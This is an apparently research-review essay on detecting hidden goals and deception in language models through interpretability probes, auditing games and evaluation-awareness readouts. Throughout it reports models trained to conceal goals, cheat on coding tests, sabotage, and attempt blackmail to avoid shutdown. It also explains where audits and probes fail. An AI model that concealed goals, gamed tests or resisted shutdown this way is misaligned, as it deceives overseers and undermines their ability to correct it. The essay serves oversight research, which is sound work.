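To train a probe for deception, researchers need activations from a model that was deceiving someone and from one that was honest. If a model makes a false statement, it may be mistaken, following instructions to play a role or trying to mislead. The right label depends on what the model believes and intends, which is what the detector is supposed to find out. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that we currently lack examples labelled confidently enough even to test such a detector,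 and they think the proposed workarounds are valuable but not sufficient by themselves.

A model's goal may also not match any label. A model that tries to get high scores from whatever is grading it might be honest when honesty scores well and deceptive when it doesn't. A deception probe could work perfectly and still miss that goal whenever the model is honest.

Even a readout trained on accurate labels can learn the wrong thing. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions, and the system chooses actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts a misleading picture, its internal states must somehow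 reflect the tampering. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to use those states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

They can label only scenes that people understand, and two very different reporters would fit those labels:

- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's account of the scene into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator checks where the diamond is.
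- **The human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

On 1,000 correctly labelled scenes, both reporters answer every question correctly and have the same training loss. They disagree only when tampering would fool a person: the translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the simulator reports that it is safe. The aligned and deceptive models posed the same problem, but here it affects the tool for reading the model. Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If people mislabelled 10 of the scenes, the simulator would match all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990, so training would favour the simulator.

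Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to collect better labels. Someone who tampers with the vault herself can correctly label scenes that would fool an onlooker. But a reporter could match her labels by simulating a more careful onlooker who checks for every trick a person might think of. If AI assistants teach people more about the world, the reporter can simulate those better-informed people instead. Such a reporter would still fail if the tampering relied on physics none of them understood. People could also try to adopt the predictor's own model of the world, but that model may have no part that corresponds to "diamond".

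Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, describes in *ELK prize results* how a reporter could earn this reward without basing its answers on what the state represents. The reporter could use the state as a random seed to select among the situations that a person would consider possible, so its answers would vary with the state.

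These counterexamples show that a training method could produce a human simulator, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues deliberately look for the worst case because they want methods that still work on systems more capable than people. Some experiments are encouraging. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work on "quirky" models in which linear probes recovered the correct answers even when the models' outputs were wrong. However, the researchers could confirm this only because they already knew the correct answers. The question about the diamond is also relatively easy because it concerns a fact about the world. Christiano and colleagues set aside questions about what an AI is trying to do, for which an auditor has no correct answer to compare with unless someone planted the goal.

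### Measuring beliefs, preferences and actions separately

In a simple enough task, researchers can check what a model's performance reveals about its internal states. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained small networks on tasks with a hidden state. In one task, the network chooses about half the symbols in a string of 0s and 1s, the rest are random, and the network gets a reward if the final number of 1s is even. Allchin used a probe to test whether the network tracked the hidden state. On new tasks of a kind that was especially hard to learn, the probe failed to find the state in 86 of 103 cases. Most of those networks also earned little reward, and high reward without the state was rare. Performance was therefore a fair guide to whether a network tracked the state, but these tasks did not reward networks for hiding anything.

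Two other studies from 2026 examined the internals of a language model agent to separate its beliefs from its preferences. In both, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had to move through a grid towards a goal square. The model was given the whole grid as text, and the researchers could calculate the best moves at every step.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) first tested a model's behaviour in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. They used six wall densities and made ten grids for each combination of size and density. On average, about 87 per cent of the model's moves were optimal, but this fell to 66.6 per cent in the grids with the most walls. A suboptimal move could mean that the model had a wrong picture of the grid or that it was not consistently pursuing the goal.

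To test whether the model's wrong moves came from inaccurate beliefs about the grid or a lack of goal-directedness, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural-network probe to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. On 11 by 11 grids, its map was correct for 75.7 per cent of squares, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. They then calculated the best moves on this decoded map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from inaccurate beliefs.

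That share is probably too high, because there are only four possible moves and some would match by chance. The decoded map also explained 82.5 per cent of the model's moves overall, fewer than the real grid did. The map did better than the real grid when the researchers allowed several likely positions for the agent and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

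Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model would pursue something that was not its goal. In one version of the task, the grid contained a key but no door to unlock. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When one of two equally short paths contained a useless key, the model collected it in 67.3 per cent of runs. They suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. It might value keys or wrongly believe that it needs one, and we can't tell which from its moves alone.

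Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, estimated beliefs and preferences together. They recorded 3,194 decisions from 200 runs on a 9 by 9 grid with a key and a locked door. For each decision, they made three measurements:

1. **Beliefs:** probes on the activations gave a probability for each possible combination of position, key and door.
2. **Preferences:** inverse reinforcement learning gave each state a value, chosen to make the model's actual moves as likely as possible.
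3. **Action:** they recorded the move that the model made.

The *belief-action gap* is the expected value of the best move minus that of the move the model made, both calculated from the decoded beliefs. Suppose the probes decode a probability of 0.8 that the agent is on square 1 and 0.2 that it is on square 2. Moving up is worth 2 from square 1 and 0 from square 2, while moving left is worth 0 from square 1 and 1 from square 2. Up has an expected value of 1.6 and left has 0.2, so if the model moves left, the gap is 1.4.

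The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Its decoded beliefs also became less precise after reasoning. On states the probes had not seen in training, their accuracy for the agent's exact position fell from 34.8 to 13.1 per cent. The smaller gap therefore doesn't seem to come from more precise beliefs about the grid.

The estimated preferences are the weakest part of this result. They predicted 29.2 per cent of the model's moves on new states before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Because the preferences were fitted to the model's moves, a better fit alone could reduce the gap. Okcu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method recovers inferred preferences rather than the model's true values.

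In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the direction it had chosen, and still moved that way. An observer who saw only the move might have concluded that the model had misread the grid.

The information in the activations was hard to use to control the model's moves. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that endorsed its second-choice move. The model always switched to that move when the probability of its first choice was below 0.7, and switched 62.5 per cent of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. Steering the activations towards a particular move worked in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. Replacing the whole activation over the last 12 reasoning tokens worked in 20.8 per cent of cases at the best layer. Arghal and colleagues could change the model's moves only by replacing activations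 in every layer at once.

Access to model internals gave both teams evidence about beliefs that they could not get from moves alone, which helped them suggest causes for some of the mistakes. It did not show them the model's goal. Arghal and colleagues took the goal from the prompt. Okcu and colleagues inferred preferences from the model's choices, so their estimates are ambiguous in the same way as any other reward function inferred from behaviour.

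## What have audits of models with hidden goals found?

Researchers test whether an audit can reveal a hidden goal by training one into a model, then asking auditors who don't know the goal to find it.

### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a game of this kind, played with a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later used the same model, explain how the team planted its goal:

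1. They trained the model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The fictitious study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that include chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor.
2. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases when talking to users, and to conceal that it was doing so.

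An auditor who saw only the outputs might notice chocolate in a banana bread recipe, a promotion for bottled water and a request for a tip, without seeing how they are connected. All three come from the model's motive, which is to do whatever it believes a reward model will score highly. An auditor has to find this motive to win the game.

Four teams of researchers looked for a model's hidden goal, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Since the successful teams had both kinds of access, their results don't show how much the model's sparse features helped.

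Later experiments with automated auditors suggest that the sparse autoencoder's training data mattered a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that earlier agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but not with one trained on text that lacked the invented documents. They worry that a sparse autoencoder may work here as a complicated search engine. An auditor finds a feature that is active on the model's odd replies, looks up the passages that activate it most, and finds the Oxford study. These documents caused the behaviour, but she could also have found them by searching for them directly.

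Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, tested AI agents on an auditing game. A single agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools won 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. It often became fixed on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42 per cent. They had used the same game to develop the agents, so both figures may overstate how well the agents would do on an unfamiliar model.

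### Fifty-six models

Testing tools on a single model can't show which ones work in general, so for *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally.

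The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, training models on either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, or 40,000 documents describing it. Many of the resulting models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. In one version, the model learned to imitate replies that didn't reveal the behaviour, and in the other, the researchers also penalised replies that confessed. With two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of discouraging confession, this made 56 models.

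The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with its target in all 13 configurations and had one extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. In each configuration, it made 896 attempts, 16 on each target model.

| Extra tool | Where its categories come from | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
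| **None** | – | 35.5% |
| **Honesty steering** | A human concept, from honest and dishonest replies | 22.3% |
| **Logit lens** | The model's output vocabulary | Little benefit |
| **Sparse features** | Reconstruction, with labels added later | Little benefit |
| **Activation oracle** | Questions in ordinary language | Helped on some models |
| **Text completion with a helper** | None: the auditor reads outputs | 58.0% |

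In the most successful tool, a helper model wrote varied openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The next two most successful tools were similar. One had the target write the user's next message (53.2 per cent), and the other supplied the first words of the target's reply (51.6 per cent).

The table is not a fair comparison of kinds of abstraction, because the tools differ in too many other ways. Honesty steering changes the model, whereas the logit lens only reads it. The logit lens and sparse features read layer 50, while steering and the oracle worked at layer 40. Each reading tool also filtered out noise differently. When the agent had to write its own openings, the same three sampling methods scored between 34.5 and 35.0 per cent, no better than chat, so their advantage came from the helper rather than the kind of information they provided.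 No published audit has varied only the choice between output-defined and concept-defined categories.

Sheshadri and colleagues built an honesty steering vector from pairs of honest and dishonest replies, so by the usual standard the label was justified. But models steered with it often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, so the label described the replies better than it described the vector's effect. The auditor wasted effort following up these false confessions.

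Results also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the target model. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of attempts on the two groups of models trained on documents. Since all four groups are the same size, its average on the other two must have been about 31 per cent. Models that learned their behaviour from documents would naturally reveal it when writing one.

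Tools that use a model's internals raised the average audit success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for document-trained models that had only imitated discreet replies. For models penalised for confessing, the success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 points lower with these tools than with chat alone. In the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and been penalised for confessing, 9 of the 12 tools lowered the success rate and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

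### Evidence that the agent didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal good evidence without helping the agent. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it.

The agent often neglected its tools. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Without a helper, the agent succeeded only about 15 per cent of the time on behaviours that the version with a helper reliably exposed. When it could write the first words of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have said anyway.

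Some tools also led the agent away from a better approach. One gave it transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that had already tested the target in a range of scenarios. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them asked about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Agents with this tool identified the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone, but identified the one that favours animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Their overall success rate fell to 30.9 per cent.

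Finally, an agent can see relevant evidence and fail to recognize what it indicates. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. Its sparse features included a closely related one for the input and output formats of competitive programming. In response, the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding but never checked for the cheating. Agents also misread evidence from outputs. When Petri's summaries described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, agents mistook this for flattery.

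Internals helped when a feature gave the agent an idea of what to ask the target. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On the version trained on documents and discreet replies, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With sparse features for AI governance and criticism of government, it asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8. It succeeded in 14 with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two of the tools that had helpers, so it didn't need the sparse features to find the behaviour.

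The gap may narrow with stronger auditors, since Haiku 4.5 is far from the most capable model available. But stronger auditors would also learn more from conversation alone, so tools that use the model's internals would have to beat a higher baseline.

### Finding the motive in sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the Oxford model with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English. They trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text without the invented documents. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it established that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models.

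Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that auditing agents who couldn't search the model's training data found its hidden goal 12 to 15 per cent of the time with natural language autoencoders, and less than 3 per cent of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations throughout the reply. Some descriptions referred to the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases".

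The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any configuration. It had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that linked them. Both tools read the same layer and learn by reconstructing activations, so this is closer to a fair comparison than the *AuditBench* table. But it compares a fixed dictionary with free sentences as ways of expressing what is in an activation, not outputs with human concepts. The network that writes the sentences also had an advantage because it starts as a copy of the audited model, which had already been trained on the Oxford documents, though a real auditor could make such a copy too.

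Three details make the result less impressive. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the network because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. Autoencoders trained on a later layer yielded mentions of specific habits but not of reward models, and an auditor facing an unknown goal wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they had decided that the old rules undervalued it. The auditors still missed the motive at least 85 per cent of the time.

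The benefit of natural language autoencoders also depended on which training data agents could search. When agents could search all of it, the autoencoders raised their success rate. Agents that could search only the first-stage data, which contained the Oxford documents, found those documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model", and the autoencoders didn't help them. These agents even did better than agents with all the data, who tended to assume that misalignment comes from later training and so searched the later data first.

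### Two models under the Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues also applied their Jacobian lens to the Oxford model. The lens lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say. They asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, give a recipe for banana bread and describe itself, among other things. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" repeatedly appeared among the lens's top 25 words in the middle layers, even for arithmetic. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the planted goal, or when they applied the logit lens to the Oxford model.

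Their second model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and had become misaligned more broadly as a result. They compared four versions of it on 40 ordinary coding requests:

- a baseline with no training on cheating
- a version that had read documents about ways to cheat
- a version that had then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning
- a version that had also gone through safety training, which left some of its misbehaviour in place

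They gave each version a request with no test to cheat on, such as writing a function to validate credit card numbers, and made it begin its reply with "I". They then counted words such as "fake", "trick", "secretly" and "hidden" in the readout. The baseline had almost none, and the other three versions had many.

The second version complicates this result. It had only been trained on text about cheating, but "secretly" and "trick" already appeared before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal and safety training weakened it, as expected. But an auditor who saw those words couldn't tell a model that intends to cheat from one trained on a lot of text about models like itself cheating.

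In both experiments, the researchers also knew which words to count. "Reward" and "bias" appeared alongside "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and an auditor who didn't know what to look for might well have ignored the first two. The lens did well at screening for a suspected problem, but these experiments don't establish how often an auditor would pick out the right words without help, or how often similar words would appear in a harmless model.

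Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since improved the lens. They found that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average it uses. Their version groups activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each cluster, and learns how to weight them, which in practice mostly means discarding the bad clusters. It revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

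### Suspecting a test without saying so

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so auditors want to know when it suspects one. It sometimes writes this suspicion in its reasoning, but it may also leave it out.

One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail. It gives the model access to a company's emails, which show that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", then "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional".

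To test whether this suspicion affected the model's behavior, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about 30 words such as "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without the change.

| | Unchanged | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning mentions a test** | 71% | 3% |
| **Attempts blackmail** | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

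With no blackmail attempts in 180 runs, the unchanged model's true rate could still be as high as about 1.7 per cent, but the altered model's 13 attempts are well above that. Suspicion of a test must therefore have restrained the model in some runs. The altered model still refused in 93 per cent of runs, usually saying that blackmail is wrong, so suspicion wasn't the only restraint. The researchers also chose the words, and removing directions for "false" and "experimental" could affect more than the model's suspicion of a test.

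This is the clearest case in which auditors learned something from an internal readout about a model's conduct that its behaviour had not shown. The work needed both kinds of category, using human words to identify which directions to remove and a change in output to show that those directions mattered.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to measure the same kind of suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and counted the model as suspecting a test in that transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to one. Two researchers checked 186 of the automated grader's decisions and agreed with 97 per cent of them.

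In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, it counted as aware of being tested in 16 per cent of transcripts, although it never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports rates of 26 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, and less than 1 per cent for real conversations. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never said it suspected a test.

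There is no correct answer against which to check these figures, so the researchers tested whether the measure moved in the right direction:

- It was higher on evaluations than in ordinary use.
- It rose when they steered the model towards a representation of being tested, and fell when they steered it away. This happened on all six evaluations they tried.
- It was the same or lower on all 11 evaluations after they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

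These checks support using the measure for comparisons, but not as a percentage of belief. A transcript counts as aware if just one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so the total is very sensitive to rare events. If each description had an independent 0.6 per cent chance of mentioning a test, 26 per cent of transcripts would count as aware. A false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per description would be enough to make nearly 5 per cent count. The rule can also miss a lot of awareness. On the blackmail test, the measure found less than the model openly expressed, because the 50 tokens often missed the passage where the model expressed it.

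It is also unclear whether some of the descriptions imply that the model believed it was being tested. One description counted as aware was "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model could recognise a benchmark's format without concluding that anyone is testing it.

### Deception probes and persona features

A probe takes much less compute to run than a natural language autoencoder, so developers could apply one to every reply. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using simple contrasts between honest and dishonest replies. They tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat, the probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive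 replies.

Even that error rate produces mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are deceptive. A probe that catches 95 of them will also flag about 999 honest ones, so only 9 per cent of the replies it flags will be deceptive. The researchers judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence. The figures also depend on accurate labels for deception, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider hard to produce.

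In earlier work cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, probes also detected when "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger, were about to misbehave.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used sparse features to study *emergent misalignment*. This occurs when narrow training, such as on incorrect advice in one field, makes a model misbehave much more widely. They compared how active each feature was before and after such training. Several of the features that changed seemed to represent misaligned characters, and one, which they called a "toxic persona", controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. Its activity could also help predict which models would misbehave. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

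The order of the steps explains much of this success. The researchers first narrowed the features to those that training had changed, then tested how these affected the model's output, and finally named them based on the texts that activated them. Someone who started with a list of concepts might not have thought of a toxic character as the link between bad advice in one field and misconduct in another. But to compare the model before and after training, researchers need a version from before the problem arose and must know which training to examine.

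### Planted and natural behaviour

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations. An agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the training much better than agents that only used prompts. The effects of a goal that emerged gradually over the whole of training might not be concentrated in such a small part of the representations. The poor results of similar tools on CHIVE, which uses behaviours that nobody planted, are consistent with this concern.

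In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so the result is reassuring about models that openly try to do harm but leaves open the harder case of models trained to conceal it.

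Audits have had some success with behaviour that nobody planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples in the data.

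Another case from the same audit shows how a concept such as deception can mislead. Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to deceive anyone. A separate method that traces effects between features supported the simpler explanation that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied more on its own result than on the tool's.

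In a similar case, Gurnee and colleagues found the word "hiding" in the lens readout before the tool had returned its wrong answer, so an alarm based on that word would have gone off before the model had anything to hide. They attribute the word's appearance to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private.

### Judging tools by what they help people do

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team argue that the field should judge its methods by tasks like these. They report that the team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well and measures its progress by experiment.

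Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, proposes using proxy tasks that have objective results and are clearly connected to a safety goal. His example is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. On this view, an auditor should use any category that helps find a planted goal, and whether it comes from outputs or from human concepts is secondary.

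*AuditBench* supports part of this case. Researchers who checked only whether a tool produced relevant evidence would have overestimated several of the tools, and testing them with an agent corrected this. But it also shows the risk of relying on a proxy, because a team that tested its tools only on document-trained models would have concluded that text completion finds hidden behaviour more than 80 per cent of the time.

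A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to choosing research by its expected impact. The commenter argues that the most important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their work would lead to. A method that describes a network's categories without translating them into human concepts might do badly on every current proxy task and still be what auditors need later.

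Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar shift. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now focuses on work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research on model cognition at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The black-box tools that did best in *AuditBench* depend on what a model can be made to write, so their lead over tools that read activations may not last.
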